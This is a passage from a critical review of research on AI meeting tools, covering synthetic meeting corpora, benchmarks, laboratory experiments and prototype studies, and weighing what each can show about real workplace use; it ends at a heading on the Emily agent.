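Porada and colleagues asked 24 people who worked professionally in meeting transcription to pick the synthetic excerpt from pairs in which the other excerpt came from a recorded meeting. They were right in 213 of 378 trials (56.3%) when OSynth had generated the synthetic excerpt, and in 43 of 54 (79.6%) when a simpler generator had. Guessing would give 50%. If raters either recognised the synthetic excerpt or guessed at random, they recognised about 13% of OSynth's excerpts and 59% of the simpler generator's.

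This is a real improvement, but the test was easier to pass than it sounds because the excerpts were only 150 to 300 words long. At OSynth's speaking rate, that is 50 to 100 seconds of a meeting that lasts 16 minutes on average. A reader can tell from such a short excerpt whether people hesitate and interrupt each other believably, but not whether a remark makes sense given last week's meeting, and that link between meetings is the main thing OSynth adds.

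A bigger problem is that the comparison excerpts came from AMI and NOTSOFAR-1, so the "real" meetings were largely role-play and conversations guided by an actor. AMI was also both the style model for OSynth's transcripts and the standard they had to meet in the realism check. The result shows that OSynth can produce short passages that look like staged meetings, but nobody compared them with meetings from a working company.

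The gap between the two generators is also hard to interpret because the simpler one used Claude Haiku, a smaller model than those behind OSynth, and skipped the realism check. Either difference could have made its meetings easier for raters to recognise as synthetic. When raters did recognise OSynth's meetings, they mentioned overly explicit agendas, tidy changes of topic and almost no overlapping speech. Rennard and colleagues made a similar complaint about AMI.

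In another test, Porada and colleagues gave an AI model 100 full transcripts, half from AMI and half from OSynth. It classified 91 of them as real, including 41 of the 50 synthetic ones. Because the model labelled nearly everything real, its judgments are a poor measure of realism, and the researchers treat the result only as supporting evidence.

### What surrounding documents add

Porada and colleagues used 238 of the OSynth meetings to test how context affects two notetaking systems, one built from OpenAI's models and one from Google's Gemini models. Each system first had only the audio, then also got its own notes from earlier meetings, and finally got a staff list, emails, slides and a voice sample from each employee.

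| Measure | System | Audio only | Plus its own earlier notes | Plus documents and voice samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks assigned to the right person | OpenAI | 0.485 | 0.504 | 0.690 |
| Tasks assigned to the right person | Gemini | 0.069 | 0.071 | 0.630 |
| Numbers and dates recovered | OpenAI | 0.680 | 0.695 | 0.883 |
| Numbers and dates recovered | Gemini | 0.960 | 0.963 | 0.975 |
| Word error rate | OpenAI | 0.162 | 0.155 | 0.144 |
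| Word error rate | Gemini | 0.099 | 0.099 | 0.095 |

The scores for assigning tasks rose from 0.485 to 0.690 for one system and from 0.069 to 0.630 for the other. The starting scores are not comparable, because the researchers gave the OpenAI system credit for part of a name but required an exact match from Gemini. Both systems improved a great deal, almost entirely at the last step.

The systems' own earlier notes helped little, probably because they contained the same mistakes. In one case the OpenAI system called an employee "Bevan" when it had only the audio, and "Devin" when it also had its earlier notes. It gave the correct name, Devon Ashby, only when it had the staff list and voice samples.

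In a smaller test with the OpenAI system, Porada and colleagues added the documents and the voice samples separately. Documents alone raised the score for assigning tasks from 0.524 to 0.752, voice samples alone to 0.698, and both together to 0.792. The documents accounted for nearly all of the gain on numbers and dates.

A benchmark made of isolated transcripts can't fully test how a notetaker attributes statements or uses related documents. If someone says "I'll send it on Friday", the words don't identify the speaker, so the notetaker needs the voice to work out who spoke and a staff list to spell the name. Isolated transcripts usually come with the speakers already labelled, which leaves the first of these steps untested. If the corpus makers have replaced the names, researchers can't check whether the notetaker would find the real one. And without emails or slides, they can't compare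 a system's performance with and without them.

The benefit also barely shows in the word error rate. In a meeting of 3,000 words, ten misheard names add only a third of a percentage point to the error rate, but they could leave every task assigned to the wrong person. This also helps explain how a poor transcript can still produce a usable summary, which may give the gist of the discussion correctly but get the names wrong.

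The size of the gain still needs confirming in real organisations. OSynth's companies have about 13 people on average, and the systems had everyone's name and voice sample, so assigning a task meant choosing from a short list. A real company may have thousands of employees, several with the same first name, and no voice samples from clients. OSynth's emails and slides are also free of typos and come from the same master plan as the conversations, while a real company's documents will contain typing errors and out-of-date plans.

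Porada and colleagues do not claim that their numbers would carry over to recorded meetings. In a small check on eight AMI meetings, extra context raised the Gemini system's faithfulness score from 3.50 to 3.63 out of 5. They read this as agreement on the direction of the effect. The support is weak, because the extra context was only the meeting's title and the system's own earlier notes, and such notes had hardly helped on OSynth. The same system's faithfulness score had also fallen slightly on OSynth when it got the full set of documents. The AMI meetings were role-played, so the check did not involve a real organisation.

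### Benchmarks from real transcripts and enterprise use

Some researchers start from naturally occurring meetings and add the parts they need for a test. In *MEETING DELEGATE*, Hu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model could stand in for an absent employee. They took 61 English transcripts from ELITR and cut each one off at points where a particular person was about to speak, which gave them 846 test cases. The model had to decide whether to say something and, if so, what. The researchers then compared its answer with what the person had said.

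In about 60% of cases, the model's answer included at least one of the person's main points. The researchers also created cases where the model should have stayed silent, by having it represent someone who was not involved in that part of the conversation. GPT-4 and GPT-4o spoke when they should have, and stayed silent when they should have, about 70% to 80% of the time.

The conversations were real, but GPT-4 wrote the briefings from the finished transcripts, so they could include what the person went on to say in the meeting. Someone who actually sends a delegate has to guess beforehand what colleagues will ask. The 60% is therefore probably higher than these models would have achieved with briefings from busy employees. On the other hand, an answer that differed from the original would have counted as a failure even if it was just as useful.

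Misheard names can also make an AI delegate less likely to respond. Hu and colleagues put invented names back into some of the ELITR transcripts, then replaced them with similar-sounding words, as a speech recogniser might when it turns "Jisen" into "Jason". When someone addressed the delegate directly, GPT-4o normally responded 94.3% of the time, but only 68% of the time with the garbled names. Newer models may cope better, but they would still need information about who was in the meeting.

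The researchers also describe a practical deployment, in which three people followed a script for about five minutes. This demonstration was therefore less realistic than the benchmark, but it showed how long the models took to reply, which the transcripts could not. The fastest model took around five seconds.

*MeetBench-XL* (Hu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) combines recorded conversations with invented questions. The recordings came from 211 Mandarin office meetings and 20 English dinner parties. Language models wrote questions for an AI assistant and inserted them about every five minutes, guided by interviews with 15 people who take part in meetings in finance, healthcare and technology. Twenty raters trying to tell the inserted questions from the original speech were right 56.3% of the time, by coincidence the same figure as for OSynth. The team calls this near-random, but its confidence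 interval of 54.1% to 58.5% excludes pure guessing.

The study's record of what people asked is its more valuable part. During a six-month deployment with three companies, 28% of questions required information from several meetings, and 41% required specialist knowledge. When a reply took more than three seconds, users gave up on 34% of their questions. The team compared its benchmark with 1,247 questions from the deployment and concluded that the overall mix was similar. But only 15% of the benchmark's questions involve more than one meeting, about half the 28% reported from the deployment.

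This difference could change a tool's score. For example, an assistant that correctly answered 80% of questions about a single meeting and 40% of questions that span several would score 74% with the benchmark's mix of questions, but about 69% with the companies' mix. A buyer could reweight the score for their own company if the benchmark reported separate scores for the two kinds of question.

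## Laboratory experiments with set meeting tasks

A benchmark measures what the software produces, and a laboratory experiment also measures what people do with it. Because the researchers set the task, they can often still mark the result right or wrong.

### Catching up on a missed meeting

Microsoft ran an early experiment of this kind in 2023 on Copilot, the AI assistant in its office software. In *Early LLM-based Tools for Enterprise Information Workers Likely Provide Meaningful Boosts*, Cambon, Hecht and colleagues gave 57 Microsoft employees the recording and transcript of a 35-minute video meeting in which four speakers followed a script about a fictional team offsite. Each participant had to write an email of 200 to 300 words about the meeting they had "missed", and 33 of them could use Copilot.

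A Microsoft web page, which gives the number of participants as 60, reports that the Copilot users took 11 minutes 13 seconds on average, about 26% of the 42 minutes 34 seconds the others took. Two raters checked each email against a list of 15 details from the meeting. The Copilot users' emails contained 11.06 of them on average, and the others' 12.40. The Copilot users therefore omitted 3.94 details per email, about 50% more than the 2.60 the others omitted, although Cambon and colleagues describe the decrease in included details as slight.

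Because the recording was scripted, the researchers knew the right answers in advance. Everyone also summarised the same conversation, so the raters could use one list for all the emails instead of a separate list for each of 57 real missed meetings.

But the script also removed most of the reasons catching up matters. Someone who misses a real planning meeting already knows part of the plan and can look for what has changed. They probably also have a reason to catch up, such as finding out whether to book a train, and may miss the trip if they overlook the date. The participants had no background knowledge, no use for the summary and nothing to lose by leaving something out. Counting details also gives a missing date the same weight as a missing lunch menu.

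The time saved depends on what people would do without the tool. The group without Copilot took about seven and a half minutes longer than the length of the recording, so most of them probably watched the whole meeting and then wrote the email. At work, many people would ask a colleague or not catch up at all. Suppose an employee misses four meetings a month and, without Copilot, would watch one recording and ignore the other three. Copilot saves her about 31 minutes on the meeting she would have watched. If she now spends five minutes reading about each of the others, her net saving is only 16 minutes a month, although she is better informed.

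Microsoft also did not assign Copilot at random. It was rolling the tool out one division at a time, so the two groups came largely from different parts of the company and may have differed in how quickly or thoroughly they worked. That could hardly explain a fourfold difference in time, but it could explain a gap of 1.34 details. A newer model might close that gap, but the difference in time should persist with any model because Copilot users saved time mainly by not watching the recording.

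Cambon and colleagues acknowledge that they chose tasks they expected to suit the tool and that the overall gain in speed was likely to be much lower. They also point out their conflict of interest as Microsoft researchers studying Microsoft products.

### Guessed and measured time savings

A companion experiment, one of two trials in *Measuring the Impact of AI on Information Worker Productivity* (Edelman, Ngwe and Peng, 2023), did use random assignment. The researchers recruited 147 people through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and had them search for information, catch up on a missed meeting and write a blog post. Those with Copilot finished in 29 minutes 42 seconds on average, compared with 42 minutes 6 seconds for those without it, with no significant difference in accuracy.

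The researchers then asked the Copilot users how much time the tool had saved them. Their estimates averaged 36 minutes, but the measured saving was 12. Those estimates imply that the work would have taken about 66 minutes without Copilot, over 50% longer than the group without it needed. The Copilot users had never done these tasks without the tool, so they had little to base an estimate on. They may also have assumed that they were working faster because the work felt easier, since 85% said that Copilot had reduced their effort.

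Surveys of time saved at work rely on the same kind of guess. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Finds AI Saves Workers Nearly an Hour a Day on Average* (2025) reports on a survey of 9,000 workers, who estimated that AI saved them about 40 to 60 minutes a day. Microsoft describes a British survey in which 20,000 government workers reported saving 25 minutes a day with Copilot.

These figures should not be divided by three, because employees may misjudge their savings by a different factor. An employee who wrote the same weekly report for years without AI may judge the saving better than a freelancer with an unfamiliar task. But the employee also has to add up many small savings over a whole day, which is harder than judging one session. The experiment does show that sincere estimates can be far too high. Researchers can therefore use a survey to establish that people feel faster, but they have to record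 working time to find out how many minutes people save, as they did in later field experiments with Copilot.

### Taking notes together during the discussion

A tool that acts during a meeting competes with the conversation for people's attention, unlike a summary, which they can read whenever they like. In *MeetMap*, Chen, Yap and colleagues (2025) tested a program that summarises each contribution to a video call in a short note and labels it as a question, idea, pro or con. In one version, participants arrange the notes into a diagram themselves. In the other, GPT-4 drafts the diagram and they correct it.

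The researchers recruited 20 people through University of Michigan mailing lists and formed ten pairs of strangers. The pairs discussed three questions about campus life, such as whether lecturers should check attendance. Each person received a different point of view, so the two had to exchange information before they could agree. Every pair tried both versions of MeetMap and a comparison set-up with a Zoom call, a shared Google document, and a live transcript and summary from the notetaker Otter.ai.

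Participants rated both versions of MeetMap significantly higher than the comparison set-up for helping them reach a consensus. They also created and edited more notes with MeetMap, and the two partners shared this work more evenly. They did not report a heavier workload.

Chen and colleagues admit that the comparison was weak. People took very few notes in the Google document, probably because the discussions were short and fast, and the researchers suggest that a shared editor with built-in AI summaries would have been a fairer baseline. Otter.ai produced a new summary about every three minutes, so participants would have seen about two in each seven-minute discussion, and 14 of the 20 found the wait confusing. This delay would matter less in an hour-long meeting, where a diagram of earlier arguments might also be more useful.

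Some participants said AI-written notes were easier to change than their partner's. This could well be politeness between strangers. Colleagues who edit each other's documents every day may not feel the same reluctance, though a junior employee might feel it more strongly towards a manager's notes. The researchers limit their conclusions to newly formed teams. They also did not test whether the AI's notes were accurate, so it is unclear whether the pairs were agreeing on a correct record.

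### A co-host that improved ratings without changing behaviour

Houtti, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Observe, Ask, Intervene*, tested a "virtual co-host" designed to make video meetings more inclusive. It tracks how long each person speaks and privately asks the quieter ones whether they have felt able to express themselves. If someone reports a problem, it sends the host a chart of speaking times and some advice, and may also tell the most talkative person to let others contribute. The co-host follows fixed rules and does not use a language model, so the results do not depend on the capabilities of 2025 language models.

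The participants were 68 students in 12 groups of four to seven. They did an exercise called Lost at Sea, in which a group adrift in a lifeboat ranks 15 items by importance for survival. The researchers picked a host at random in each group. Seven groups had the co-host and five did not. Assignment was mostly random, but the researchers adjusted it to keep the numbers balanced.

In the first five groups with the co-host, participants received its criticism only twice, once because of a participant's typing error. The researchers therefore added two groups in which they triggered the messages themselves.

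Groups with the co-host reported fewer communication problems (an average score of 6.18, compared with 8.45 in the other groups) and said that status influenced the discussion less. Ratings of teamwork and discussion quality did not differ significantly. The statistical tests treat the 68 students as independent, although members of each group rated the same meeting, so the evidence is weaker than it looks.

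Interviews with 18 participants suggested that the co-host's criticism had changed little. One host spoke for 68.7% of the meeting and finished in about 13 minutes, compared with a median of 28. The host dismissed the advice, reasoning that anyone with something to say would have said it. Two of the three most talkative people who were interviewed had not noticed the messages. Ratings were also better in the groups where the co-host had never criticised anyone. Houtti and colleagues conclude that the co-host's presence, and perhaps its questions, led people to rate the meeting more highly, much as a placebo might.

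The co-host would have seemed successful if the study had relied on the questionnaire alone. It failed to change behaviour in the experiment, but it is less clear that it would also fail at work. Houtti and colleagues think a manager who feels responsible for a team might take the criticism more seriously than a student host did, or ignore it during the meeting and talk to the quieter members afterwards. Employees might also be less candid than students. One participant warned that a hostile boss could use the speaking times against people. Houtti and colleagues later tested a different agent, Emily, both in the laboratory and at a firm.

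### Group decisions with a right answer

Other researchers have tested whether an AI facilitator helps groups make better decisions. They use "hidden profile" tasks, in which each member knows only some of the facts and the best option becomes clear only when the group combines them. Groups often fail because they keep discussing what everyone already knows.

In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) gave such a task to 138 groups of three strangers, who used a text chat to choose the best of three job candidates. The facilitator, based on GPT-5, summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members and argued against early agreement. It was not given the correct answer. A third of the groups had one facilitator that wrote to everybody, a third had a private facilitator for each member, and the rest had none. Without a facilitator, 32.6% of groups chose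 the best candidate, compared with 56.5% of groups with either kind.

Part of this gain may have come from groups agreeing more easily. A group counted as correct only if all three members voted for the right candidate, so a two-to-one vote for that candidate was a failure. Groups with a facilitator were much more likely to vote unanimously. Groups with private facilitators revealed only slightly more private facts about the right candidate than groups with no facilitator (1.9 compared with 1.7), but they did as well as groups with a shared facilitator, which revealed 2.3.

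*Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier experiment in which 281 groups of five chose a fictional city to host a sporting event. Groups with a GPT-4o facilitator brought up 2.9 more of the 30 available facts than groups without one, and all five members contributed a new fact in 61% of them, compared with 39%. But groups with either an AI or a human facilitator were no better at picking the right city.

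| | City task, GPT-4o | Hiring task, GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| What members favoured at first, given their own facts | All the same wrong city | Each a different candidate |
| When the AI wrote | Every 90 seconds, and when addressed | When it judged that a message would help |
| What counted as success | A majority for the right city | All three votes for the right candidate |
| Correct without a facilitator | 31% | 33% |
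| Correct with the AI facilitator | 23% | 57% |

The better result may not be due to the newer model, because the tasks and the facilitators' instructions also differed. In the hiring task, one of the three members presumably favoured the right candidate at the start, while in the city task all five initially favoured the same wrong city. Alsobay and colleagues have released their software and data, so another team could run GPT-5 on the city task to find out how much the model matters.

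Neither experiment shows that a facilitator would improve decisions in a company. Córdova and colleagues point out that many real decisions have no correct answer, and that the relevant facts are not neatly divided between members. For example, the members of a hiring committee may all have read the same applications and still disagree about what makes a good colleague. Prompting them to share more facts would not settle that disagreement.

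### Planted and spontaneous errors

In spoken meetings, an AI agent also has to find the right moment to talk. *Jarvis* (Oh, Hiraki and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent that listens to a discussion of a document and speaks up if someone misstates a fact and nobody corrects it. In 14 Zoom sessions, 23 people discussed a research paper with one of the study's researchers, who made false statements from a prepared list. For example, the researcher might say that one group of users was 10 times larger than another when the paper's figure was 200 times. Participants knew there would be planted errors, but not which statements were false.

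The agent acted on 52 of the 84 planted errors (62%), and people corrected another 10 before it could. It therefore acted on 70% of the remaining 74, compared with 77% of the false statements in a set of synthetic conversations. The mix of errors differed between the two sets, so the synthetic setting may account for only part of the gap.

Planted errors could be unusually easy to catch, because the researchers know what their system can detect. The participants also made 32 mistakes of their own, and the agent acted on 19 (59%). Oh and colleagues take the similarity between this rate and the rate for planted errors as evidence that the planted errors were a fair test. Other studies could copy this useful check, but with only 32 cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 42% to 74%. The spontaneous mistakes also arose in the same artificial task, and the agent had the document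 that could settle them. In an ordinary meeting, somebody might misremember what a customer said on the phone, with no document to check it against.

Of the 164 corrections and answers the agent prepared, only one was wrong and 15 were partly right. Being corrected was still socially awkward, and one participant described it as "a little embarrassing". The researchers expect this awkwardness to grow with differences in status, but they did not design their sessions to test this.

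### Which claims about work these experiments support

When Microsoft presented its 2023 findings to customers, it said that "the productivity gains are real". In the technical report, however, Cambon and colleagues rightly warned against treating the same experiments as an assessment of overall productivity. Laboratory experiments are good at showing that a tool speeds up a defined task, or that a facilitator can help a group without knowing the answer. To estimate the hours saved per employee, a company also needs to know how often the task comes up and how people handle it now. Microsoft's researchers had planned to study real organisations next, and *Generative AI in Real-World Workplaces* (Jaffe, Shah and colleagues, 2024) was their second report.

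Laboratory experiments also work well for comparing two designs of the same tool, if people's reactions to the difference don't depend on rank. Córdova and colleagues found that people preferred the shared facilitator to the private one, and suggest that companies may also find the shared one more acceptable. But the participants in *Observe, Ask, Intervene* wanted criticism to stay private, even when it was aimed at someone else. A public prompt is more likely to bother an employee whose manager is in the meeting, so the preference for a shared facilitator is a poor guide to what a company should buy.

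None of these experiments can show whether people would keep using a tool. The MeetMap sessions were among the longest, at about two and a half hours. Participants in the Jarvis study rated their willingness to use the agent in their own meetings at 3.52 out of 5, but they had spent only about an hour with it.

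## Prototypes tried on people's own recorded meetings

In a set-task experiment, participants already know the goal, which is a problem when testing a tool meant to help them keep to it. In *Are We On Track?*, Chen and colleagues used employees' own meetings to avoid set tasks and groups of strangers. Trying their prototypes live would have raised practical and privacy problems, so they replayed recorded meetings with the AI added.

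### Replaying a meeting with AI added

Fifteen employees of a global technology company took part. Eleven worked in research, and four were managers. Some had attended the same meeting, so the group donated recordings and transcripts of 12 meetings rather than 15. The meetings lasted 50 minutes on average and ranged from a daily project meeting between two people to a weekly team meeting of 24. Eight were recurring.

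Before each interview, the researchers ran the AI on the recording and picked two or three segments of about five minutes. They chose moments where the AI had detected a new topic or goal, or where its output indicated that it should ask a question. Each participant then joined an hour-long video call and watched the segments from their own meeting with both prototypes. As the recording played, the software sent each speaker's words to GPT-4, as it would in a live meeting.

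One prototype was the sidebar that links topics to goals, and the other was the on-screen question. When the question appeared, participants could vote for a group discussion, agree that there was a problem but skip the discussion, or say that the meeting was on track. The rest of the group was not there to vote, so the software showed a simulated result.

### From remembered thoughts to imagined reactions

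Chen and colleagues adapted this method from video-stimulated recall, an interview technique common in education research. A teacher might watch a recording of her lesson, pause it where she abandoned an explanation, and say what she had been thinking. The recording helps her recall a thought she actually had, though her account of it may still be wrong.

Participants in this study instead had to predict what they would have done if the tool had been there. Their recordings gave them much more to go on than a description of an imaginary meeting would have. For example, someone who sees a question pop up while a colleague is explaining a dataset knows who would be interrupted and whether the explanation mattered.

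The researchers call their prototypes technology probes, meaning working software that people try so researchers can learn how they might use it. The researchers did not set out to measure how well the software performed.

### Goals and topics in the 12 recordings

Chen and colleagues also coded what people did in the recordings. These counts do not depend on GPT-4 or on anyone's imagination.

Only four of the 12 meetings stated specific goals. In eight, somebody went through the topics at the start. Scott and colleagues had distinguished the two in their 2024 interviews, describing a goal as what a meeting is meant to achieve and an agenda as the way to get there. In three meetings the goal became clear only during the conversation, and in seven, new topics shifted the discussion. Six meetings ran out of time, and four failed to cover important topics. Five teams had shared a written agenda,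 but none of these agendas set a time for each item. Somebody returned to the stated goals to check on progress in only one meeting.

The question prototype interrupts if nobody has made the goal clear in the first five minutes. Based on these counts, it could have had grounds to interrupt as many as eight of the 12 meetings. But several participants said that in recurring meetings everyone already knows the general goal, so there is no need to state it. The rule could therefore produce a false alarm every week in an established team, whereas in a laboratory group, five minutes without any mention of a goal may well mean that people are lost.

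Twelve meetings are far too few to estimate how common any of this is. The sample was not random, and even if it had been, four out of 12 would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 14% to 61%. The recordings do show that meetings without a stated goal are easy to find in at least one company.

### What people said about the prototypes

When a question interrupted the recording, 13 of the 15 participants began by asking themselves what the meeting's goal was. With the sidebar, 10 started by interpreting the AI's list of goals instead of coming up with their own. Both prototypes led people to notice things they had missed. One participant had not thought anything was off track until the sidebar showed a topic that seemed unrelated to the rest. Another realised that an issue probably concerned only two people, who could have discussed it separately.

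Six participants first accepted the sidebar's goals as accurate and found errors only after further questioning. They would probably have rated the AI well if the researchers had asked them at first sight. All six had been in the meeting, so a colleague who had missed it would have been even less likely to notice the errors. However, the interviewer's questions may have encouraged some of them to look for faults, so the figure is weak evidence of how often the AI was wrong.

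Six of the 11 non-managers feared that the question prototype would single them out for straying off topic. One worried about "being seen as unprofessional". Four felt exposed by the sidebar too, because it might reveal how little they had contributed. Three of the four managers worried instead that junior colleagues might have even less of a voice if managers alone decided when the group should stop and reflect.

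Junior participants often said they noticed when a meeting drifted but hesitated to speak up because they felt it was not their place. Yet one participant who felt little responsibility for keeping meetings on track said they would steer the group back if there were a question on the screen. The question might make them feel allowed to speak, and several participants thought an AI could raise a point without anyone feeling attacked. Alternatively, it may be easier to say this in an interview than to do it in front of a manager. The study cannot separate these explanations.

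### Which findings needed real meetings

| Finding | Source | Could a set task have produced it? |
|---|---|---|
| Only four of 12 meetings stated specific goals | Recordings | No, because the researcher supplies the goal |
| In three meetings, the goal formed during the talk | Recordings | Only if the researcher withheld the goal, and the rate would then depend on the instructions |
| In seven meetings, new topics shifted the discussion | Recordings | Partly: strangers can digress, but they have no other shared work to bring up |
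| Six of 11 non-managers feared being marked as off-topic | Interviews | It could produce embarrassment, but not fear for one's standing at work |
| Six participants accepted the AI's goals, then found errors | Interviews | Yes, and the researcher could check the AI's goals against the instructions |

Researchers had to talk to employees to learn about the fear of being marked as off-topic, but they may not have needed the recordings. The same employees would probably have raised this worry if an interviewer had just described the prototype. One participant illustrated it with a meeting of hundreds of people, far larger than any of the 12 recorded meetings. The recordings were more useful for getting reactions to particular moments. For example, one participant complained that the AI had asked about the goal just after the group had settled it.

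A laboratory would in some ways be a better place to study misplaced trust in the AI's goals, because researchers could plant a wrong goal in the sidebar and count how many people noticed. But laboratory participants could check the sidebar against their instruction sheet, whereas employees have to check it against an understanding that nobody has written down. A laboratory study would therefore probably make the errors look easier to catch than they are at work.

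### Reasons to trust the complaints more than the praise

Participants focused on 10 to 15 minutes of their recorded meetings, which averaged 50 minutes. The researchers chose those minutes because the AI had produced output for them. Participants could explore the rest of the recording, but the study does not show how often the question prototype would interrupt over a full hour, or how often it would stay silent while a discussion drifted.

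This selection probably made the prototypes look better than they would in ordinary use, so the complaints are more convincing than the praise. Six of the 15 found that the questions missed important information or lacked relevance, and six said the sidebar was easy to overlook.

Chen and colleagues did not score the quality of the AI's output, so when a participant rejected a question, it is unclear whether GPT-4 had misunderstood the meeting or the participant disliked a fair criticism. One participant said they would be frustrated by a "wrong question" about a topic they had just covered, which could be either. A newer model would help only if GPT-4 had misunderstood. Participants could help settle this by scoring GPT-4's questions alongside a current model's for the same meeting segments. Newer models should reduce the delays that four participants complained about. They would not remove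 the fear of looking unprofessional, and might even increase it, because people find it harder to dismiss an AI that is usually right.

Another weakness is that individuals tried the prototypes alone, although the prototypes were meant for groups. The 12 meetings had 90 attendees in total, but only 15 people took part in the interviews. Eight of them had mainly listened in the meeting they donated, so they were often imagining an interruption to someone else's talk. A participant's private vote for group reflection does not show that colleagues would have agreed to stop, or that the discussion would have been worth the time.

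The researchers also excluded confidential material and needed consent from everyone present, so the sample was unlikely to include the meetings where exposure would hurt most, such as an argument about pay or a tense negotiation. Six out of 11 may therefore understate the share of employees who would worry about being marked as off-topic. The study also could not show whether reflecting on goals makes meetings better, which researchers later tested in a field experiment.

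### An assistant for meetings that have not happened yet

The same six researchers also tested a tool that people use before a meeting. For *What Does Success Look Like?* (Scott, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2025), they asked 18 employees of a global technology company for details of three upcoming meetings: a familiar one and an unfamiliar one that they were organising, and one they were due to attend and expected to be ineffective.

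Participants discussed each meeting for about 10 minutes with the Meeting Purpose Assistant, a chatbot built on GPT-4 Turbo. It asked what they wanted to achieve and what might go wrong, then summarised their answers. A researcher stayed on the call to clear up confusion and ask about participants' reasoning, a method called participatory prompting. After the meetings, participants filled in a survey about how they went.

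One participant sent the summary to the other attendees, "and they all brought topics of discussion". Another said the conversation had prepared them to switch to Plan B, which they did. A third said it had not helped, because somebody else was running the meeting.

These reports describe what people did, so they are better evidence than guesses about what people would do. But they do not show that the chatbot improved the meetings, because there was no comparison group. Participants had also picked one of their three meetings because they expected it to go badly, and such meetings often turn out better than expected, with or without a chatbot.

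The effects of the researcher's presence are also hard to separate from those of the software. Every participant said more to the researcher aloud than they typed to the chatbot. Scott and colleagues suggest that this could partly reflect demand characteristics, the tendency of participants to behave as they think a study wants. One employee came to see an annoying meeting as worthwhile after "even having this conversation", but that conversation was with the researcher as well as the chatbot. Scott and colleagues describe the follow-up survey as "a loose test" of whether the effects lasted.

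The obstacles participants ran into are probably more informative than the benefits, because they came from the details of real meetings. Topics for recurring meetings sometimes arrived an hour beforehand or during the meeting, so participants had little to reflect on earlier. Some people did not want to type out the technical background. One said he would be less likely to use the tool for one-to-one meetings, which often cover sensitive topics.

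In another case, an employee needed to find out whether a director saw any value in her project, so that she could cancel it if not. The assistant listed a lack of interest as a possible challenge, but she would have considered it a success to discover this early. A better model might have understood that. Access to company documents could also spare people much of the typing, though it would not make them more willing to discuss confidential matters with software.

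### Recaps judged by people who were there

A recording matches ordinary use much more closely when the tool works after the meeting, because a summary would arrive then anyway and nobody has to imagine an interruption. In *Summaries, Highlights, and Action Items*, Asthana, Hilleli and colleagues (2023) asked seven Microsoft employees to bring a transcript of a work meeting from one or two weeks earlier. During a 90-minute interview, the software turned each transcript into two kinds of recap: a short list of key points and tasks, and a set of chapters that opened to show more detailed summaries and the transcript. Participants then corrected the recaps and said what they would keep, share or delete.

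Participants generally preferred the short list as a reminder of a meeting they had attended, and the chapters for understanding a discussion or catching up on a meeting they had missed. But six of the seven found some of the highlights irrelevant to them. One complained that the recap listed a tiny correction for them to make but left out their main task. An outside rater checking the recap against the transcript could easily have marked the correction as accurate without knowing that it hardly mattered. Another participant found that the recap left out a long discussion that had ended in a decision to use a smaller dataset.

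Asthana and colleagues argue that outside raters miss such problems because they only read the transcript and are not part of the group. The software had also learned from people outside the group. The researchers trained the model that picks out highlights on labelled meetings from AMI and ICSI, so it learned what counts as important partly from role-played meetings about designing a remote control. For the chapters, the training data came from crowd workers, who had marked changes of topic in 12,600 meetings. This training may explain some of the irrelevant highlights, but the study did not compare the model with one trained on attendees' labels.

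Attendees are good at spotting items that are wrong or unimportant to them, but they may not notice what a recap has left out. Of the four participants who managed to add a missing note or task, three needed the transcript to come up with one. One person had attended their meeting while driving. Raters with a checklist, as in Microsoft's 2023 experiment, are better at noticing omissions. Researchers could get some of both advantages by asking attendees to write down what mattered before they see the recap.

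The study also shows why companies should be careful about learning from what users do with a recap. When participants added or edited a note, they consistently did so to make it more useful to them. Deletions were ambiguous, since people said they might delete a task because it was finished, redundant or wrong. One participant hesitated to delete anything in case it was important to somebody else.

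Because the transcripts were sensitive, Asthana and colleagues used their own small models instead of the most capable ones available. Four participants found the wrong pronouns attached to their names, a mistake that was more frequent with non-Western names. A current model should make fewer such errors and handle long discussions better. But even a better model would not make one recap equally relevant to everybody, since a manager and an intern need different items at the top. The software would need information about the reader to tailor the recap. The study had only seven participants, and five of their meetings involved research interns, so it can't show how these needs vary across a company.

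### Invented data, then a team's own

*MeetingCoach* (Samrose, McDuff and colleagues, 2021), which predates the wide use of large language models in office software, tested a dashboard first with invented data and then with data from real meetings. The researchers recorded 28 meetings of eight teams at a technology company over four weeks. Partway through, 16 team members rated a static mock-up filled with invented data. At the end, 23 people completed a survey about a working version with data from their own meetings, and nine gave interviews. The dashboard showed how much each person had spoken, when people asked questions, and whether their faces looked positive or negative.

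In the mock-up, participants rated a timeline of the topics discussed as one of the three most useful features. The timeline never reached the working version. The researchers found it difficult to identify agenda items in the recordings and to tell a short item from small talk. In the mock-up they had used invented data and drawn the topics in themselves, so they could test whether people wanted the feature but not whether it could be built. Language models have since made topic detection far easier, and the sidebar in *Are We On Track?* does something similar during the meeting.

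Participants reported that the working dashboard made them more aware of how their meetings had gone. But they saw it only after the four weeks of recording, so Samrose and colleagues could not observe whether this awareness changed how they behaved in later meetings.

### Live use without the conversation

Researchers can put a prototype into live meetings with fewer privacy problems if it doesn't record what people say. *Exploring a Real-time Feedback Display of Non-verbal Cues in Online Work Meetings* (Chow, Rutishauser and colleagues, 2025) tested Novecs, a program that uses the webcam to detect the user's own smiles, nods, gaze and posture. It runs on the user's computer, collects no audio, and shows the results only to the user. Eighteen people in Switzerland and Canada completed the study, and the usage data cover 279 of their ordinary work meetings. Each participant ran the program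 without feedback for at least the first five meetings, to get used to it running.

Novecs fits the original idea of a technology probe better than the replayed meetings do. Chow and colleagues quote a definition in which a probe collects information about a technology's use "in a real-world setting". Their participants could describe from experience, without having to predict, what it was like to glance at the display while a colleague was talking and how its usefulness varied between types of meeting.

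Of the 30 people Chow and colleagues recruited for live use, 12 dropped out because they were too busy, had too few suitable meetings or ran into technical problems. The busiest employees are probably underrepresented among the 18 who remained, although they may find an extra display the most distracting. The protection for colleagues also limits what the program can do, since it cannot detect that a discussion has drifted without access to what everyone says. Researchers would have to give the question prototype that access to test it in live meetings.

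## The same tools tested in the laboratory and at work

If one tool does well in a laboratory and another does badly in a company, the tools themselves may explain the difference. Testing the same tool in both places rules this out. Houtti and colleagues did this with Emily, an agent that collects feedback about a meeting and uses it before the next one. Their January 2026 paper is probably the closest direct comparison for an AI meeting tool.

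### How Emily works

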